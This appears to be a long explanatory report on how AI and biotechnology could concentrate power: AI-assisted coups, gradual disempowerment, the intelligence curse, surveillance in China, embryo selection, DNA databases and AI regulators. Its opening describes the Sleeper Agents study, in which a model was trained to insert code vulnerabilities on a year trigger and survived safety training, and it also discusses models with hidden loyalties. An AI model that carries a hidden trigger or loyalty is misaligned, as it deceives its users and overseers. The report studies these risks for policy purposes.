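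In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, demonstrated a simple version of this by training a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Hiding a political loyalty through years of varied work would be much harder, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary safety training and still be deceptive.

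The third factor is exclusive access. If one company or government agency had much better AI than everyone else, the few people controlling that AI could use it to plan a coup, design weapons, break into computers and win over the public. The danger is greatest if nobody outside the organization knows yet what the AI can do.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and share the models' most powerful abilities with several independent institutions. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to stop any one person from commanding enough of it to take over. These measures would partly restore the old protection against coups, because a plotter would again need several parties to cooperate.

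The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it could be to ensure that AI models refuse illegal orders. Hegseth demanded that the Pentagon be allowed every lawful use, which would in principle still let a model refuse an illegal order, as American soldiers must. But somebody has to decide during an operation whether an order is legal, and the Pentagon does not want the supplier to make that decision. Whoever holds a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing, so the safeguard depends on controlling who can change the model.

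### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that doesn't require anyone to seize power. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions need human work and thought to function, so they can't neglect people too badly. The second protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

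AI could remove rulers' dependence on other people through a long series of sensible decisions. A company that lets AI choose its investments may beat one that waits for a manager's approval, and a government that automates its tax office may provide a better service for less money. At each step, an organisation that keeps people in charge falls behind. People also invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the next replacement easier.

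Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could make states less dependent on their citizens for taxes, security and law. A government funded by taxes from AI companies loses less revenue if its citizens are poor or uneducated. An automated police force won't refuse to fire on a crowd, and it can find the organisers of a protest before the crowd gathers. If AI also drafts and interprets the laws, they may become so complicated that people need AI to understand their own rights. Elections could continue, but they would have less and less effect on how the state is run.

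Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if a democratic government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the state would control citizens' income and no longer depend on them economically. Citizens would be safe only as long as the government remained answerable to them, and the same changes would make it less answerable.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence over what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Present rulers and owners might not be safe either, because AI could make decisions too quickly for them to supervise. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to industrialists. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, today's rulers and owners will absorb AI at first but may not stay in control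 of it.

The account by Kulveit and colleagues is better at explaining why institutions might stop needing people than why people who still had formal authority would never use that authority. A parliament that noticed the trend could require human approval for important decisions or forbid AI systems from owning property. They suggest both measures, but warn that countries that adopt them may lose ground to countries that don't. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the same competitive pressure that weakens safety rules. It also needs time without a major setback to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

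### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the resource curse to AI. They describe an "intelligence curse", in which powerful organisations lose their incentive to invest in people once they get their income from AI. They expect it to start in large office-based companies. These companies would first hire fewer beginners, because AI can do simple tasks cheaply, and later replace more senior staff, including the chief executive in the extreme case.

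The damage would spread beyond the lost jobs. Governments fund schools partly because educated workers produce more and pay more tax, and that reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Drago and Laine point out that even if parents always prefer human teachers, that preference doesn't give a government a reason to fund schools.

They think the effect could be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and somebody has to pump it. An oil state therefore has a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do. AI, by contrast, keeps improving, and with good enough robots it could also replace the people who maintain it.

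Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare to show that technology has changed rulers' dependence on other people before. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could arm itself and dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to equip large armies, so rulers came to need many more soldiers, and economic inequality fell. The example supports the idea that cheap, widely available tools spread power. AI resembles both metals, since many people can run a downloaded model but few can afford a large data centre.

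### Where the three accounts disagree

| | Who removes people's leverage | How fast | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | A leader, executive or official who takes over a state | Possibly very suddenly, once AI can stand in for accomplices | Models that refuse to help, checks for hidden loyalties, and several suppliers |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Nobody in particular, as companies, states and individuals each follow their own incentives | Through many small steps | Measuring human influence, limiting what AI may decide or own, and stronger democratic control |
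| Drago and Laine | States and companies that no longer profit from investing in people | Earlier in office work, later where the work needs robots | Defences against catastrophe, AI that makes workers more productive, and stronger democracy |

In the coup scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, the AI has to obey someone, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people may gradually lose control even if each AI system does what its operator asks. Better control of AI would therefore help less against gradual disempowerment than one might hope, and it could make a coup easier if the wrong person had that control.

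The remedies can also work against each other. Drago and Laine want to spread AI as widely as possible and oppose concentrating it in one national project. Spreading it widely would deny a plotter exclusive access, but it would do little about the competition that pushes every company to replace its staff. Strict limits on AI might slow that competition, but enforcing them would require a strong authority, which a plotter could try to capture.

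Drago and Laine accept that spreading powerful AI would also help attackers, so they want better defences first, including checks on people who order synthetic DNA. Another reason they want defences first is that they think a catastrophe would give governments an excuse to centralise AI. The plan depends on the defences being ready in time, and the US government's slow progress on DNA screening suggests they might not be.

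### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most direct evidence that AI helps rulers control people comes from an early study of Chinese police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They identified the contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies.

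Local agencies bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a large local district) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations. To test whether unrest caused the purchases, the researchers used only the part of local unrest that they could predict from local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. With this method, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

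It is harder to establish whether the technology worked, because police buy more of it where they expect unrest. The researchers therefore compared how places reacted to weather that usually brings people onto the streets. The weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, and about half as large where police had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, nor did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies.

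The result for AI alone is only moderately strong, because it is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level with some sets of controls but not others. Unlike the weather, the purchases were under people's control, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues also caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI.

A year after police departments bought the technology, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This reduces the number of people whose obedience the police need on the street, though the force is still far from automated.

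The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent, including products for private customers. Spending on repression therefore paid for some of the technology's further development. In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest.

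In "To Repress or to Co-opt?" (2021), political scientist Xu Xu tested a further claim, that rulers who can watch people better also give them less. He compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance, and found that local governments spent more on security, arrested more activists, and provided fewer public goods. This fits the dependence argument closely, because a government that can identify its few determined opponents has less need to keep everyone content. But both studies cover only China, which has an unusually capable police state, and neither covers the AI agents of 2026.

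### The shrinking American labour share

If AI makes workers less necessary, their share of national income should fall. American workers received 51 per cent of gross domestic income in the first quarter of 2026, according to a calculation by the Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip cited in WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026). Official data put workers' share of the country's output at its lowest since records began in 1947.

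Workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises. WSWS, a socialist news site, reported that workers' pay grew by 0.8 per cent in the first quarter, while corporate profits grew by 2.7 per cent.

Much of the decline came before modern AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own measure, which includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information (2026). FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page of official statistics, puts the fall over the last year of that period at 1.8 per cent, or about one percentage point. So about ten of the 11 points had been lost by mid-2025. One point in a year is still more than twice the average pace since 2000, so AI could have added to the decline recently.

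GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of well-paid work abroad among the other causes of the long decline. S&P Global (2026) reports that AI has been a leading contributor since the pandemic, partly because companies are spending heavily on data centres and partly because higher productivity lets them delay hiring. Only the delayed hiring means that AI is replacing workers. The effect of data-centre spending could reverse if the investment boom ended.

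Labour's share also depends on how income is defined. Gross domestic income includes taxes on production and imports, so higher tariffs can lower labour's share without making owners richer. ITIF (2026), a think tank that doubts there is a crisis, points out that some of the income that did not go to workers went to the government rather than companies.

The labour share is also an indirect measure of power, and Drago and Laine suggest a more relevant one, which is where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supply about 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By this measure, the curse would be under way when rich countries began to get a similar share of their revenue from AI companies. In the 2024 fiscal year, corporate income tax supplied about 11 per cent of US federal revenue, and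 personal income and payroll taxes supplied more than 80 per cent. The US government still depended heavily on people with incomes, even if it depended less on them as workers than it once did.

### What could keep rulers dependent

AI still needs people to run it, so a ruler who replaces soldiers with AI comes to depend on engineers, chipmakers and power-station staff. They may be few, but each is hard to replace, and Anthropic showed that they can refuse when it rejected the Pentagon's terms. A single refusal may achieve little, though. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, much as other Chinese officers took over from General Xu. Specialists can protect the public by refusing only if most of them join in and want something for the public as well as for themselves. AI is also taking over some of their work, which makes them easier to replace over time.

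Pensioners give us better reason to doubt that people lose everything once nobody needs their labour. Most no longer work and none will be conscripted, but the United States spends about a third of its federal budget on their pensions and health care, because they vote and younger people expect to grow old. Votes can protect people who have no economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a state that still needs their children, and that human officials count the votes and put the results into effect. Nobody has tested whether the protection would survive without those conditions.

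Citizens can use new technology as well. "Social Media and Protest Participation" (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) found that a 10 per cent rise in the use of VK, a social network, increased the number of protesters in a city by 19 per cent during the Russian protests of 2011. But VK also increased support for the government, and in 2014 its founder, Pavel Durov, left, saying that allies of President Putin had taken control. AI can also help people inspect their rulers. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers started using a program called Rosie to search legislators' expense claims for suspicious spending. Rosie worked because Brazil publishes those claims, and a government that fears inspection can stop publishing them. So AI probably helps citizens most where rulers already have to answer to them.

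Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 a person, and the country is among the most democratic in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and honest civil service Norway had before it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that oil discoveries made most countries less democratic, but not those that were already fairly democratic. Drago and Laine think few countries could copy Norway.

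That may be too gloomy about the countries where AI is most advanced. The United States and much of Europe already have elections, courts and a free press, so they are closer to Norway in 1969, when it found its first big oil field, than to Equatorial Guinea. Norway's success is good evidence that a democracy can survive large revenues it did not have to raise from its citizens. It is much weaker evidence that a democracy could survive having an army and civil service that no longer needed them, because Norway's government still needed Norwegians as teachers, soldiers and officials, and most of them still worked and paid tax.

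## How biotechnology could entrench rank and control

An army that no longer needs citizens gives a ruler one way to make an advantage last, and biotechnology might offer others. Rich parents could choose genes for their children, police could keep DNA records that help identify people not yet born, and a company or country could control medicines that everyone else needs. Whether any of this entrenches power, the fourth step of the joint argument, depends on whether the advantage builds up across generations or spreads as costs fall.

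### How embryo selection works

An IVF cycle typically produces about five embryos that a clinic could implant. A laboratory can take a few cells from each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. This selection doesn't change the embryo's DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

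The average gain over an unselected embryo is roughly:

gain = E(n) × σ × √(r²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The trait's standard deviation is σ (15 points for IQ), and r² is the share of the trait's variation between people that the score explains. The formula halves r² because the scores of embryos with the same parents have half the variance of unrelated people's scores.

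Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, used a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ among a group of young Greek men. For ten embryos E(n) is 1.54, so the formula gives 1.54 × 15 × √0.0215, or about 3.4 points. When they simulated embryos from real genomes, they found an average gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. For 1,000 embryos E(n) is only 3.24, so having a hundred times as many embryos would only roughly double the gain.

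### How large the gain is

Most of the disagreement about embryo selection is about r², the share of variation in a trait that a genetic score explains. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered a future with much better genetic knowledge. According to a blog post about their paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. To capture all of that variation, a genetic score would have to explain half of the variation in IQ.

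The geneticist Sasha Gusev calculates a much lower ceiling in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Gusev relies on a large study of siblings that attributed 14 per cent of the variation in IQ to common genetic variants. The American company Nucleus Genomics says the model it launched in September 2026 explains about 19 per cent, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Putting each figure into the formula gives these gains in IQ points:

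| | r² | Best of five embryos | Best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 projection | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 2019 estimate | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |

Nucleus advertises 14 points, but that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Without selection, parents would on average get an average embryo, so choosing the best one would gain them about 7 points, as the company's white paper acknowledges.

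Much of Nucleus's apparent progress beyond Gusev's ceiling comes from a statistical adjustment. The company tested its score on siblings in the UK Biobank, a research database that measures reasoning with a two-minute test. When people retake that test, their two scores correlate at only about 0.6. Nucleus adjusts for this noise to estimate the effect on underlying ability, whereas Gusev's ceiling of 14 per cent refers to test results as measured. If Nucleus used a reliability of 0.6, its unadjusted figure would be about 11 per cent, which is below the ceiling. The adjustment is reasonable, because parents care more about ability than about luck on a short test.

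A gain of 7 IQ points would matter if parents could count on it. By comparison, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. But the score is a weak predictor for any particular child. By Karavani and colleagues' formula, if a score explains 19 per cent of the variation, the 95 per cent range is 26 points either side of the prediction, compared with 29 points without a score. They also tested a more predictive score, for height, in families with an average of ten grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

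The advertising industry's watchdog reached a similar conclusion about Nucleus in September 2026 and recommended that the company stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo in a batch. Nucleus said it would appeal, and in December it was still offering to predict intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that a competitor, Herasight, also screens for IQ.

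Doctors and independent researchers are unconvinced even about screening embryos for disease. ASRM (2025), the professional society for American fertility doctors, advised clinics not to offer it yet. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined breast cancer scores, found mostly modest differences between embryos and does not support using the scores alone in routine care.

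Real couples would also gain less than the formula suggests, because the best embryo may not survive. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen modelled two groups of IVF patients. Using the best genetic score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would, in theory, add about 3 IQ points. Once Branwen accounted for how many eggs patients produce, failed implantations and miscarriages, the gain fell to 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other.

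### Who can buy it, and whether the gain adds up

Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025 at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000 and describes the customers as overwhelmingly rich. Reading DNA will probably keep getting cheaper, but a woman still has to take hormones for days and have a doctor collect her eggs. Branwen doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever go through IVF to select embryos.

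Lower prices alone would not make access equal. The scores for height and IQ work considerably worse in populations without European ancestry, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. British law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*, but a rich British couple could travel to a country with looser rules.

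Whether selection could create a lasting upper class depends heavily on whom the children marry. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so a parent with a 7-point genetic advantage and a partner with none will have children who are 3.5 points ahead on average. Suppose selection always adds 7 points:

| Generation | Family selects once, partners' families never do | Family selects every time, partners' families never do | Both families select every time |
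|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 28 |

A family that selects every time but marries outsiders can never get more than 14 points ahead, because each marriage halves its lead. The advantage grows without such a limit only if the families that select also marry one another. Rich people tend to marry other rich people, but few groups have married only among themselves for a century, or about four generations. In that time the price of selection would probably fall and other families could start selecting too.

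The figure of 28 points is also too high. Selection gradually uses up the variation it depends on, and when people marry partners with similar genes for a trait, their embryos differ less. Gusev adds that some studies found that variants linked to higher ability in a child had the opposite association through the parents, which could partly reverse the gains in later generations. Gusev thinks it more likely that researchers don't yet understand the scores, which is also a reason not to project them over a century.

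Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger ones possible over several generations. They also described a faster method, in which a laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and repeat. Each generation would take six months or less, so several rounds could produce a far larger gain before any child was born.

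Branwen guesses that this would cost $1 million to $100 million at first, so few families could afford it. But one set of highly selected embryos could supply many families, so the cost per child could fall quickly, though parents would have to accept children less closely related to them. The method is still at the research stage. City News Service reports that Conception, a start-up backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. If the method becomes practical, the first buyers could gain a large lead in a few years, and the reassuring arithmetic about marriages would no longer apply.

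### The dispute over enhancement

Philosophers were debating these inequalities before polygenic scores were on sale. Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a shared human nature. He feared that the idea of equality might not survive if the rich could engineer superior children, and he wanted governments to regulate the technology before that became possible.

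The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that people have equal rights because they have certain basic capacities, such as the ability to act for reasons. In his view, having far more of those capacities than necessary doesn't give someone greater rights. Fukuyama's political worry remains even if Buchanan is right, because enhanced people might still refuse to treat others as equals. Elites have often denied other people's equality without any real biological difference to point to.

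The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned about the child. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that people can question and reject their upbringing, but not a genetic design their parents chose for them. They may therefore find it harder to see their lives as their own, and their parents gain a kind of power over them that they can never have over their parents.

This objection applies most strongly to gene editing. Parents who select an embryo don't alter anyone, and if they had chosen another embryo, this child would not exist. Habermas could answer that the child still grows up with parents who paid for intelligence and may expect to see it.

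Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) that people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky. He argued that if parents choose those talents, success looks earned and a disability looks like someone's mistake. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025) makes a related conservative case that embryo screening stigmatises disability and erodes unconditional love.

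Defenders of enhancement reply that parents already pay for tutors and doctors without giving up on solidarity or love. Luck would also remain overwhelmingly important, because the predicted IQ has a range of 26 points on either side. But Sandel's argument depends on what people believe, and Nucleus's slogan, "Have Your Best Baby", encourages them to believe they are in control.

In "Procreative Beneficence" (2001), the Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, even if this maintains or increases social inequality. But some benefits of intelligence are positional, meaning they depend on being ahead of others. Each couple may have a reason to select for intelligence to help their child get one of a university's 100 places, but if every couple does so, the university still admits 100 students.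 Much like two DNA suppliers that both skip screening, the couples then gain no advantage over each other.

Savulescu can reply that many other benefits aren't positional, since a more capable doctor also helps patients. But he has not endorsed the existing tests, which he and his co-authors called "not ready for prime time" in *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection* (Polyakov, Amor and colleagues, 2022).

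Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler took inequality more seriously in *From Chance to Choice* (2000). They argued that justice could sometimes require a government to make genetic improvements widely available, or to restrict those that only help people compete. Buchanan later added that governments would have their own reasons to spread useful enhancements, as they did with schooling and vaccines, because more capable citizens produce more.

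That is the best argument that enhancement would spread, but it depends on governments still needing productive citizens. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, as Drago and Laine fear, a government would have much less reason to pay for anyone's embryo selection, though the rich could still buy it.

### DNA databases

Police in many countries keep DNA profiles of people they have arrested or convicted, but police in Tibet have collected DNA much more widely. Emile Dirks of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated in 2022 that they had taken between 920,000 and 1.2 million samples since 2016. That would be a quarter to a third of the region's population, including children and many people not suspected of a crime. Thermo Fisher, an American company that had sold DNA kits to the police there, stopped doing so at the end of 2023, but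 Chinese companies make similar equipment.

A DNA database can also identify people who never gave a sample. Standard police profiles can identify close relatives, and the more detailed data that ancestry companies collect can identify distant ones. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues calculated in 2018 that a detailed database covering only 2 per cent of a population could find a third cousin or closer relative for almost anyone in that population. Investigators can then use family trees to work out who the person is. Californian police used this method in 2018 to identify a serial killer who had escaped them for decades, so it can also serve an ordinary public purpose.

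Police can use DNA to identify who left a trace or who is related to whom, but not to learn what anyone is planning. The evidence that it helps governments prevent protest is therefore much weaker than the evidence that facial recognition does so in China. DNA is unusually useful for identifying people over the long term, because they can't change it and a sample from a parent will help to identify children born years later.

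Falling costs will not necessarily weaken this form of control, because they let more governments build DNA databases without giving citizens comparable power over the police. An independent enough court can still stop a government. Kuwait passed a law in 2015 requiring DNA from everyone in the country, but its constitutional court struck it down in 2017.

The United States is mainly trying to keep genetic data away from outsiders. Members of both parties introduced two bills in September 2026, according to National Law Review. The Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522) would require the Department of Homeland Security to treat systems that hold genomic data as critical infrastructure, a category that includes power grids and water supplies. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, would coordinate security for these systems and train federal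 staff to protect them.

The companion bill (H.R. 10569 and S. 5502) covers biotechnology and the factories that use it. It would give the department 45 days to plan how to protect them under existing arrangements, and would later require it to look for anything still unprotected. Like the DNA screening bills, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

A Justice Department rule already prohibits certain transactions that would give China and five other countries bulk human genetic data. The rule took effect in April 2025, has a threshold as low as 100 Americans, and covers even anonymous data, Mondaq reports. These measures could stop a hostile state from building a database of Americans, but they would do much less about lawful holders of the data. When the testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the genetic data of about 15 million customers was among its main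 assets, and a nonprofit led by its co-founder bought the business for $305 million. The two new bills concern security, so they would not settle who may own such a collection or when police may search it.

### Patents, platforms and drug ingredients

A patent usually lasts 20 years from the application, so the advantage it gives is temporary, and courts can end it sooner. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer and dominated American testing for them until 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene. Competitors announced cheaper tests almost immediately.

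Companies can also prolong a drug monopoly with additional patents. AbbVie's main American patent on the arthritis drug Humira expired in 2016, but the company had obtained more than 100 others. Cheaper versions reached Europe in 2018 and the United States only in 2023. The seven extra years were worth billions of dollars to AbbVie, but they fall far short of an advantage passed down through generations.

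AI tools for biology can spread within months. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, but withheld the code. By November, researchers at MIT had released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anyone, including companies, could use.

In *AI’s Large Looting Models?*, a report for the campaign organisation ETC Group, Thomas argues that large technology companies will gain control by turning the genetic diversity of plants, animals and microbes into private data, often without the consent of the communities where it came from, and by selling the computing power that everyone else needs. By the end of 2024, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia had all entered the field.

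Thomas also cites a survey that found 97 companies working on generative biology in 2024, which is evidence against control by a few. But about three quarters of them were working on drugs, and nearly every large pharmaceutical company had a partnership with at least one. A small company can copy a published model but not private data, and it still needs a rich partner for clinical trials. Established companies are therefore likely to share in small companies' success even if they don't own the best software.

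Drug ingredients give China more immediate leverage, though they have little to do with advanced biotechnology. According to Mondaq, China controls the key starting materials for 94 per cent of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic; 74 per cent of heparin, which prevents blood clots; and 70 per cent of acetaminophen, an ordinary painkiller. It gained this position largely by making old medicines cheaply. The position reinforces itself because factories elsewhere close when they can't compete, and their workers' skills are lost.

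Congress addressed a related problem in the BIOSECURE Act, passed as part of the annual defence law for 2026. The act stops federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from certain Chinese companies, and from contracting with firms that use them for federal work, but it does not by itself create another source of amoxicillin.

Other countries can rebuild production if they are willing to pay for it. In 2020 Austria agreed to contribute about €50 million, a small sum for a government, to keep a penicillin factory in Kundl open. If China cut off supplies to win a dispute, many more governments would probably spend the money, and the threat would become weaker each time it was used. But a new factory takes years to build, and patients who need an antibiotic can't wait that long.

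## National regulators and independent inspectors

The joint argument ends by calling for better institutions. Its earlier steps imply five things that an oversight institution needs:

- It needs access to information, because companies usually learn first what their models can do.
- It needs authority to stop something, because a company that holds back alone loses ground and so has a reason to ignore advice.
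- It needs to revise its rules quickly, because a rule written for this year's models may be several doublings out of date when it takes effect.
- It needs independence, because companies and officials with a stake in the outcome will try to steer it.
- It needs reach over all relevant actors, because one careless DNA supplier or AI developer can undo everyone else's care.

Some of these needs conflict. Inspectors who work inside a company learn more, but they may come to see things its way.

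### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, nobody may sell a product until an agency approves it, and the maker has to supply the evidence. In September 1960 an American company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, but the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept ruling the application incomplete. She could do this without proving that thalidomide was dangerous, because the company had to show that it was safe. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States.

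A licence protects the public only if the agency issuing it has good information. The US Federal Aviation Administration licenses aircraft designs but lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. Boeing concealed from the agency how much it had expanded the role of a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The agency had the authority to refuse approval, but it lacked this information and was too dependent on Boeing to get it. It approved the aircraft in 2017, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

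Biology already has a licensing system of this kind. American laboratories must register with the government to keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but the system covers only the agents on its list. Civilian inspectors can stop work even at a military laboratory. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted work with these agents at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland because of safety failures.

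Requiring a licence only to release an AI model would miss some dangers that arise before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would not yet have needed a licence, because OpenAI had not released them. METR had argued in a January 2025 post that testing models before release is not enough, because they can be dangerous earlier. A licence would therefore also have to cover training or internal use.

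It would also have to be quick. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application. In that time, a measure that doubles every three and a half months grows about sevenfold. Some people would welcome a ten-month wait for each new model, but only if rivals elsewhere had to wait too.

China comes closest to licensing AI. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. Its regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so licensing does not have to be slow. But much of the assessment concerns political content, so it protects the ruling party as well as the public.

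### Government testing bodies

Britain and the United States have put much of their expertise in bodies that can test AI models but not block them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI tests the most powerful models before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by its American counterpart. Developers have a good reason to give AISI access because it finds faults they would want to fix, but no law obliges them to act on its findings.

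The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By May 2026 the five leading American developers had all agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

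CAISI has good access but little independence. In April the White House removed its new director after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before its parent, the Commerce Department, forced them offline, but its results apparently had little influence on that decision. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI had $10 million a year, no permanent head and a new, informal duty to report to a White House office. Defenders of the reporting arrangement hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

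The public can't easily judge what the American tests achieve. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would give CAISI a legal basis and up to $20 million. That would make CAISI harder for a president to abolish, but CAISI still could not stop a release.

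The EU AI Office has legal force because the Commission can fine developers and restrict their models. It can also question company staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

The office's main weakness is a shortage of staff. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that it had about 145 employees when it gained its new powers, including roughly 35 who supervised the most powerful models. That work would probably require more than 150 people, and EU salaries compete poorly with those at AI companies. Even if all 38 new recruits joined the team, it would have only about half that number. The office also has less reach in practice than its formal powers suggest. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s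 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that many of the companies that received its information requests in August had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined its informal talks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun admitting outside evaluators, as it had promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may object to them in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's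 assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk, needs permission to publish.

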